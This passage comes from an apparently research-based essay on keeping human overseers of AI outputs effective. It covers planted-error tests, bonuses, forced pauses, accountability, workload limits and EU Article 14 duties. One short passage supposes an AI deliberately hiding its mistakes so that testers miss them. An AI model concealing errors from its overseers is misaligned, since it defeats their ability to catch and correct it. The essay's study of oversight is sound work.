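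Many experts also see too few test cases for their scores to be reliable. For decisions about individuals, a common minimum is that 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. Buser and colleagues calculated that a screener had to see an average of 214 fakes to meet that standard. The number rose to 324 in the last half-year because most screeners were scoring near the top. A lawyer who reviews 20 AI-drafted memos a week, one in 20 of them with a planted error, would take about four years to see 214. Her employer could still pay her a bonus for each planted error she finds, since that doesn't require a precise score, but it would have little basis for penalising her.

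The hardest requirement is that the employer must know what is wrong in a case. The employer only needs to make a change that is certainly a mistake, which doesn't require knowing the right answer to every part of the case. For example, a programmer can break one line of working code without knowing whether the rest is flawless. Yin and colleagues also suggest adding real cases that the AI is known to get wrong, though they warn that this changes the mix of cases.

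Both methods work less well when the AI is better than its judges. People who plant errors will probably choose ones that people can find, while the AI's remaining mistakes may be of kinds nobody has identified. Judges could then do well on the planted errors and still miss most of the real ones. The difference would be larger if the AI were deliberately hiding its mistakes.

Making the planted errors as subtle as the real ones may not help either. In the general version of Yin and colleagues' model, a worker who is indifferent to risk chooses the effort at which

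ρb · q′(e) = c′(e),

where q′(e) is how much a little more effort improves her chance of catching an error and c′(e) is what that effort costs her. If she couldn't recognise the error however long she looked, q′(e) is zero, and no bonus will make her try. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers for 16 hours without improving on them seem to have been close to this position.

### Bonuses for working independently

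An employer without planted errors might pay people for reaching their own answers. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a simple model of why people defer to an AI. Someone who has to choose between accepting the AI's answer and working out her own will accept it when

P(AI is right) ≥ P(she is right) − λ/(γ + β),

where λ is the cost of working it out, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Because of the last term, she may accept the AI's answer even when she would do better herself. A bonus for correct independent answers can cancel that term, if the employer knows how costly her effort is and how often she would be right.

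The experiment tested this on 180 American adults, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. Participants saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, then either accepted the suggestion or chose from 16 categories themselves.

| | Ordinary pay | Bonus on every picture | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for a correct answer of one's own | none | 3p | 6p |
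| AI suggestions accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses clearly changed how often people accepted the AI's suggestion, but it is much less clear that they changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report that both differences in accuracy are highly significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would not be significant in an ordinary test with 60 people in each group. The targeted bonus did more on pictures where people usually outperform the AI, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%, though that is still only a quarter of a standard deviation.

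Multiplying accuracy by the number of pictures completed gives about 16 correct answers per person with ordinary pay, 17 with the bonus on every picture, and 15 with the targeted bonus. The targeted bonus produced the highest accuracy but the fewest correct answers. Participants who could earn it also reported a higher mental load, which seems to explain part of their slower pace.

Some people collected the bonus by choosing to answer for themselves and then entering the AI's suggestion. The rate at which people's own answers matched the AI's was 17% with ordinary pay and 45% with the bonus on every picture. Part of the increase must be honest agreement, because people who answer more pictures themselves will agree with the AI more often. But one participant admitted that when the AI confirmed an answer, "I would go ahead and take the additional bonus payment."

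A bonus for catching planted errors is harder to earn by copying the AI, since copying earns nothing on those cases. Paying for accuracy has also had mixed results. Google DeepMind's raters worked more slowly when they could earn a bonus, but the AI's wrong verdicts still misled them. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier research on online work, in which Ho and colleagues found that performance pay improved quality only on tasks where more effort could improve it.

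### When employers stop paying for careful work

An employer may decide that careful work has become too expensive. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who can choose high or low effort. High effort always produces good work, while low effort only sometimes does. The employer sees the result but not the effort. The crucial assumption is that AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only a little easier.

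Suppose that high effort always succeeds, low effort succeeds 80% of the time, and good work is worth 45 to the firm. Without AI, high effort costs the worker 6 and low effort costs 4. The worker gets nothing for bad work, so the firm has to pay at least 10 for good work to make high effort worthwhile. At that pay, the worker expects to net 4 from either high effort (10 − 6) or low effort (8 − 4). The firm earns 45 − 10 = 35 from high effort. If it settled for low effort, it would have to pay only 4 but would earn 36 − 4 = 32, so it pays for high effort.

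With AI, high effort costs the worker 5 and low effort costs 2. The job has become easier, but the extra cost of careful work has risen from 2 to 3, so the firm now has to pay 15 to get it. The firm would then earn 30, whereas it earns 34 if it pays 2 and accepts low effort. So it stops paying for care, one output in five is bad, and the worker's gain from the job falls from 4 to nothing. The firm also earns less than the 35 it made before AI. Fahn and colleagues show that this can happen when workers are free to adopt AI on their own, because each worker saves effort by using it.

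The worker in this example has no other source of income. If the worker could gain 10 elsewhere, the firm would have to pay 12 even for low effort, and would earn 24. The firm would then do better to pay 15 for careful work. Fahn and colleagues therefore argue that policies that improve workers' alternatives can preserve careful jobs and sometimes make the economy more productive.

In Colliard and Zhao's model, finance workers can earn more as AI improves, because the firm keeps paying them to make an effort. In Fahn and colleagues' model, workers lose that extra pay when the firm stops paying for effort. Firms that employ people to check AI outputs could do either, depending largely on how much a missed error costs them. A firm that doesn't pay for the harm its errors do to patients or customers will stop paying for careful checking sooner than it should.

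Fahn and colleagues' paper is a general theory of jobs and does not study oversight. Its main assumption comes from studies of work such as writing and customer support, where AI helped weaker workers most, and it might not hold for checking. If an AI tool finds the relevant page and confirms that a quotation is genuine, it could help a careful reviewer more than a careless one, and employers could then pay less to get careful work.

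### Tests and professional pride

Bonuses and hidden tests might weaken an expert's own reasons to check, as small payments and imposed minimums did in some of the classic experiments. How much this matters depends on what those reasons are. In the simple case, with effort costing e²/2, let m be how much it matters to the overseer to catch a real error, and let h be her satisfaction in examining any case properly, whether or not it contains an error. She then chooses effort of

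e = ρb + pm + h.

The part of her motive that depends on catching real errors, pm, shrinks as the AI improves, just as accuracy pay does. If m is 20, it adds 0.2 to her effort when the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, but only 0.02 when it is wrong in 0.1%. So a bonus can do little damage to this part of her motive when the AI is very accurate.

Pride in thorough work doesn't shrink in that way, so an employer has more to lose by damaging it. If a testing scheme cuts this pride, h, from 0.4 to 0.1, the scheme reduces effort unless ρb is more than 0.3. With 5% of cases planted, a bonus of 5 would leave effort lower than before, while a bonus of 10 would raise it. Knowledge at Wharton concludes that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but that doesn't mean an employer can safely ignore them.

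None of these studies measured whether planted errors weaken experts' motivation. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect fake bombs to motivate airport screeners, who almost never find a real one and would otherwise get little feedback on how well they are doing. Screeners would probably find their scores more motivating, they add, if fewer of the fakes looked unrealistic. The food bank's volunteers worked harder for performance pay and showed no sign of being discouraged by it, but they weren't professionals and nobody was testing them for mistakes.

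A hospital could therefore begin by privately showing radiologists which planted errors they had found and missed, and add a bonus only if that didn't help. People who label data for a few cents an item have less professional pride at stake, so for them a bonus is probably the better starting point. In either case, the employer should announce the tests. Yin and colleagues ask for transparent policies out of fairness to workers, but their scheme also needs transparency to work, since planted errors only motivate people who expect them.

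## Changing the task so that checking happens

Bonuses and hidden tests give an overseer a better reason to check. An employer can also change her task by warning her about doubtful answers, hiding the AI's answer until she has given her own, asking her to account for her decisions, or sending her fewer cases. These changes address different causes of missed errors, so a warning that helps someone who trusts the AI too much may not help someone who has only 15 seconds per case.

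### Warning overseers about doubtful answers

Qazi and colleagues found in an earlier trial that physicians with AI training still followed ChatGPT's errors. They designed a second trial to test a remedy for this misplaced trust, with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases, three of which contain errors in ChatGPT's advice. The treatment group sees ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, a colour-coded rating of its advice from three other AI models. The registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, predates enrolment and contains no results, so it does not show how much the ratings help when the advice is wrong or whether they lead physicians to reject good advice.

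A physician who underestimates ChatGPT's accuracy will have less reason to check its answers once she learns the benchmark figure. The students in Skitka's first experiment similarly underestimated their aid's accuracy. She also can't tell from an average which case to doubt, and the benchmark's cases may be easier than her patients'.

The colour-coded rating is more promising because it can direct a physician's effort to the cases that need it, but only if the models that produce the ratings don't make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. Suppose ChatGPT makes 100 errors, and a physician without ratings misses 40. With ratings, she catches 90% of the errors marked red but only 20% of those marked green, because green reassures her. If the rating models mark 70 errors red and 30 green, she misses 7 of the red and 24 of the green, or 31 in total. If they share most of ChatGPT's mistakes and mark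 only 20 red, she misses 66. On these numbers, she misses more errors with ratings than without them once the models mark more than about 43% of the errors green.

Using three raters instead of one doesn't remove this risk, since models with similar training may all approve the same wrong answer. The trial could also make the ratings look better than they would be in a hospital. If researchers write the errors into the advice, as they did in the earlier trial, the other models are less likely to share those errors than the ones ChatGPT makes by itself. A hospital would have to measure how often its raters approve ChatGPT's own mistakes.

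Ratings take little of the physician's time unless they produce many false alarms. If the raters also marked 10% of the 900 correct answers red, she would see 90 false warnings and 70 true ones, or only 20 true ones if the raters shared most of ChatGPT's mistakes. She might then reasonably start to ignore the red ratings.

A general warning that the system can make errors is simpler and takes almost no effort to add. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people preselect job applicants using a dashboard with AI recommendations. People who read such a warning checked the applicants' information more thoroughly than people who received only general instructions. They also rated their own decisions as better, but that doesn't mean the decisions were better. People who checked more chose more suitable applicants, but they may have been more careful or capable to begin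 with. It is unclear whether the warning would still have any effect after months of correct recommendations.

### Answering before the AI does

An overseer who sees the AI's answer first may let it shape how she interprets the evidence, or never form her own view. Hiding the answer until she has committed to her own is one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt quick decisions to make people think. Doctors and pilots already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

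*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such measures on 199 American adults recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a note when the AI was unsure. Under the three measures, others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to see it.

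| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | AI with a forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Rating of the system's complexity (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The last column combines all three measures, which did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that committing to an answer works better than waiting half a minute.

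Forced pauses made people much better at dealing with the AI's errors, though still far worse than people who had no AI. They did not improve overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its suggestion appeared at once and about 67% if they had to pause. So the pauses raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when it was right. If people responded the same way to a better AI, the pauses would lower overall accuracy once the AI was wrong in less than about 21% of cases. At an error rate of 5%, they would lower it by nearly 4 points.

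This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, and the five-point loss might be due to chance. But any measure that makes people more sceptical of every suggestion will have such a break-even point. Forced pauses are easiest to justify where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

These changes also take time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 scans adds up to 50 minutes. Experts who must answer before seeing the AI's answer can take as long as they would without the AI, which removes much of the reason for having it.

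People also found the forced pauses more complex. They trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less willing to use it, but neither difference was significant. Across all the designs, people tended to do better on the AI's errors when they liked and trusted the design less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which deals with AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

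Buçinca and colleagues asked whether forced pauses mainly help people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, the pauses helped both groups find the right ingredient, raising the share who did by 21 percentage points among people who enjoy hard thinking and 17 points among people who don't. On the harder test of finding both the ingredient and the best replacement, the gains were 9 points and 3 points, and the 3-point gain could be due to chance.

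Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of forced pause failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The paper also cites research in which showing only part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but worked less well than showing the whole solution.

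Making checking easier is a more attractive option than making acceptance slower. *AI Watchdog* describes another study in which breaking an AI's data analysis into editable steps and assumptions helped users verify and correct it. In five further experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided.

Experts who answer before seeing the AI's suggestion can still be persuaded by it, as the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study sometimes were. An overseer can also save effort by typing a quick guess and then accepting whatever the AI suggests. But her first answers leave a record of how accurate she is alone and what she does when the AI disagrees. Her employer could send some of those disagreements to a second person, the arrangement that did better than ordinary AI advice in Berger and colleagues'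 study.

### Answering for the outcome or for the check

Accountability, the expectation of having to explain oneself to somebody, gives an overseer a personal reason to make an effort. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt the automated aid had taken over responsibility for their tasks missed more events and followed more wrong instructions. The correlations were substantial (0.44 for missed events and about 0.6 for wrong instructions), but they came from only 39 people who answered the questions after the task.

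Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in a flight simulation. According to Kupfer and colleagues' summary, automation bias fell when people were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making overseers accountable for either of these may therefore lead them to check more, though being accountable mainly for speed gives them a reason to check less.

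Accountability had a less clear effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did double-check it more and make fewer errors, but the researchers had not planned this analysis, and such pilots may simply be more conscientious. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so having to explain themselves to an experimenter may add little. The study dates from the 1990s, and newer tests with professionals seem to be rare.

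Telling people that they are responsible, without changing what happens to them if they fail to check, is weaker still. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, people who read about their responsibility for the decision did not check more than the control group.

An employer also has to choose whether to hold an overseer accountable for outcomes or for how she checks. Outcome accountability has the same weakness as pay for accuracy. Most outcomes are good whatever she does, so her employer could easily reward her for careless work or reprimand her despite careful work. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in a year's 2,000 cases, and one in five missed errors is eventually discovered. A reviewer who reads nothing has about an 11% chance of finishing the year with no known failures, while one who catches 80% of the errors has about a 34% chance of at least one.

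Holding people accountable for outcomes works better where results are frequent and clear. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, people who were held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than people who were held accountable for their method. Forecasters learn how each question turned out, but a radiologist may never learn that she missed a bleed.

Holding overseers accountable for their checking avoids this problem, because they can be asked about any case, including one where the AI was right. But asking them to justify their judgements may not be enough. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) ran two experiments in which participants had to justify their judgements on randomly chosen trials. This made participants less confident but did not change their accuracy or how they reached their judgements. They were weighing several cues and had no AI to oversee, so the result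 may not apply to overseers who would otherwise accept an AI's answer without reading it.

The larger danger is that written justifications become mere paperwork, since a reviewer can have a chatbot write hers. Because the extra checks in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment were ineffective, it may be more useful for an employer to ask a reviewer to record one test that would have failed if the code were wrong, along with its result. Somebody could rerun that test, and a vague request for the agent to look over its own code would not count.

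### Workload, rotation and cases without AI

None of this helps an overseer who has no time to check. In Skitka's second experiment, telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions had no detectable effect. These students followed an average of 3.31 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students told only that they could verify them. The students were steering a simulated aircraft at the same time, and being told to verify did not free any attention for checking.

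A workload limit makes careful checking possible. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day to check 200 cases, which gives her 1.8 minutes for each. At that speed she catches 30% of the errors, but with four minutes per case she catches 80%. If she spent four minutes on each of 90 randomly chosen cases and left the other 110 unchecked, she would catch 36% of all the errors. She would catch more if selective automation picked the 90. The comparison depends on how much accuracy she loses by hurrying, which an employer can measure. Hiring more reviewers to check the other 110 cases just as carefully would raise the share of errors caught to 80%, but would take more than twice as much expert time.

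Besides time, the grading experts who worked with Faas and colleagues wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI had decided, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues combined these requests with a model of good work from organisational psychology to derive 12 recommendations for designing oversight software. In that model, jobs should be stimulating, build mastery, allow autonomy, involve other people and make tolerable demands. The recommendations are aimed at motivation, and the researchers did not test in the workshops whether following them would help anyone find more errors.

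Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, makes a related argument that oversight depends on relationships between people as well as on the software. A confident AI answer may make a doctor less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion, so she misses the disagreements through which professionals learn. Banks also proposes that users work with developers, who can fix recurring errors that users could otherwise only catch case by case. Fixing an error at its source has the practical advantage that no one has to stay vigilant for it. Banks bases the argument on sociology rather than experimental results.

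#### Rotation

Rotation is meant to counter fading attention and to give overseers practice in work they no longer do. The evidence for it is indirect. The circuit-board experiment gives little support for a universal half-hour limit on attention, and in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation, monitoring suffered because participants had other tasks. That suggests giving overseers separate periods for checking and for other work. However, switching takes time, and someone who takes over midway through an AI agent's long task may not know what it has already done.

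#### Regular cases without AI

Unaided cases keep an overseer in practice and show how well she works alone, but they may not keep her attentive. The Polish endoscopists had plenty of unaided practice and their detection rate still fell, whether or not the AI was the cause.

Withholding AI from some cases can also harm patients. At the detection rates in the Swedish screening trial, a clinic that screened 10,000 women a year and withheld AI from a tenth of them would find about half a cancer fewer per year, out of about eight in that group. Although this would reduce overall detection only slightly, it would be serious for a woman whose cancer was missed.

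The clinic could avoid most of this loss by having radiologists read a random tenth of the mammograms alone and record a verdict before seeing the AI's marks. Every patient would still get the benefit of AI, the radiologists would get regular practice, and the clinic would learn how often they notice what the AI misses. Answering first takes extra time, which makes it unattractive as a general rule, but limiting it to a tenth of cases keeps that time down. The radiologists would know that they were about to see the AI's marks, though, so their first readings might be less careful than unaided ones.

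### A legal duty to oversee

The European Union has written one of these remedies, awareness, into law. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, providers of high-risk AI systems must enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. They must also enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

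Training about automation bias helped Skitka's students resist wrong instructions, but it didn't help them notice events that the aid had missed. Awareness of the bias may therefore do little to help an overseer catch cancers or security flaws that an AI misses.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, Article 14 goes further. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because Skitka's students did no better when they shared a screen with a partner, whereas Cymek's pairs found far more targets than individuals when the second inspector could not see the first one's marks.

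*Automation Bias in the AI Act* explains why the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. A single bad decision rarely proves bias, and in many disputes nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Courts would probably rely on experts, who might look at records of how quickly the overseer decided. Providers may do no more than put a notice on the screen, or they may protect themselves by exaggerating the doubts about every output, which would lead overseers to overturn correct answers and harm the organisations and people who rely on them.

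#### When the duty does harm

Ben Green (2022) makes the more basic objection that a required check is worse than useless if it doesn't work, because it reassures the public about a bad algorithm and shifts the blame from the people who bought it to the staff who operate it. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, he surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and found that they rely on a kind of oversight that most research suggests people can't reliably provide.

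One of his examples is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The decision to use such a system on the public mattered more than anything the detective did afterwards.

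Green also criticises guidance that treats frequent disagreement with an algorithm as proof of meaningful oversight. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and they tend to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. If an AI is right on 990 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who has to overrule it on 50 of them will overturn at least 40 correct answers.

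He would replace the duty with a requirement that the agency show, with evidence, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that evidence, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

#### The case for keeping it

Green doesn't want to leave decisions to algorithms alone, and there are good reasons to keep a person responsible for catching errors. Overseers catch some errors, and in Chanda and colleagues' study they caught about a third of the AI's. The duty to catch errors also gives somebody the authority to stop a system, and it requires organisations to pay for oversight when the harm from missed errors falls on others. Without that duty, an organisation could respond to evidence of weak checking by dropping the check and keeping the savings.

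The duty could also be made more demanding. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a notice that changes nobody's behaviour should not satisfy it. It proposes that the technical standards now being drafted refer to current research on how people work with AI. According to the paper, testing every oversight arrangement would be best, but lawmakers are unlikely to require something so expensive for all high-risk systems. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, proposes that American agencies test whether staff can still detect failures after using a system for a long time, and whether their workload leaves them time to check. He reports that people who had come to rely on direct answers later missed even obvious errors, so a test on the first day could be misleading.

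These proposals are similar to the first half of Green's. They differ most when an oversight arrangement fails its test. Green would then bar the agency from using the algorithm, which seems right for a face-matching system that is nearly always wrong. A ban is less convincing when a tool improves on existing practice even though its overseers miss many of its errors, as may be the case with AI-supported mammography. In that case, a hospital could keep the tool, judge it by the combined results of the AI and the radiologists, and stop presenting the radiologist's signature as protection against cancers the AI misses.
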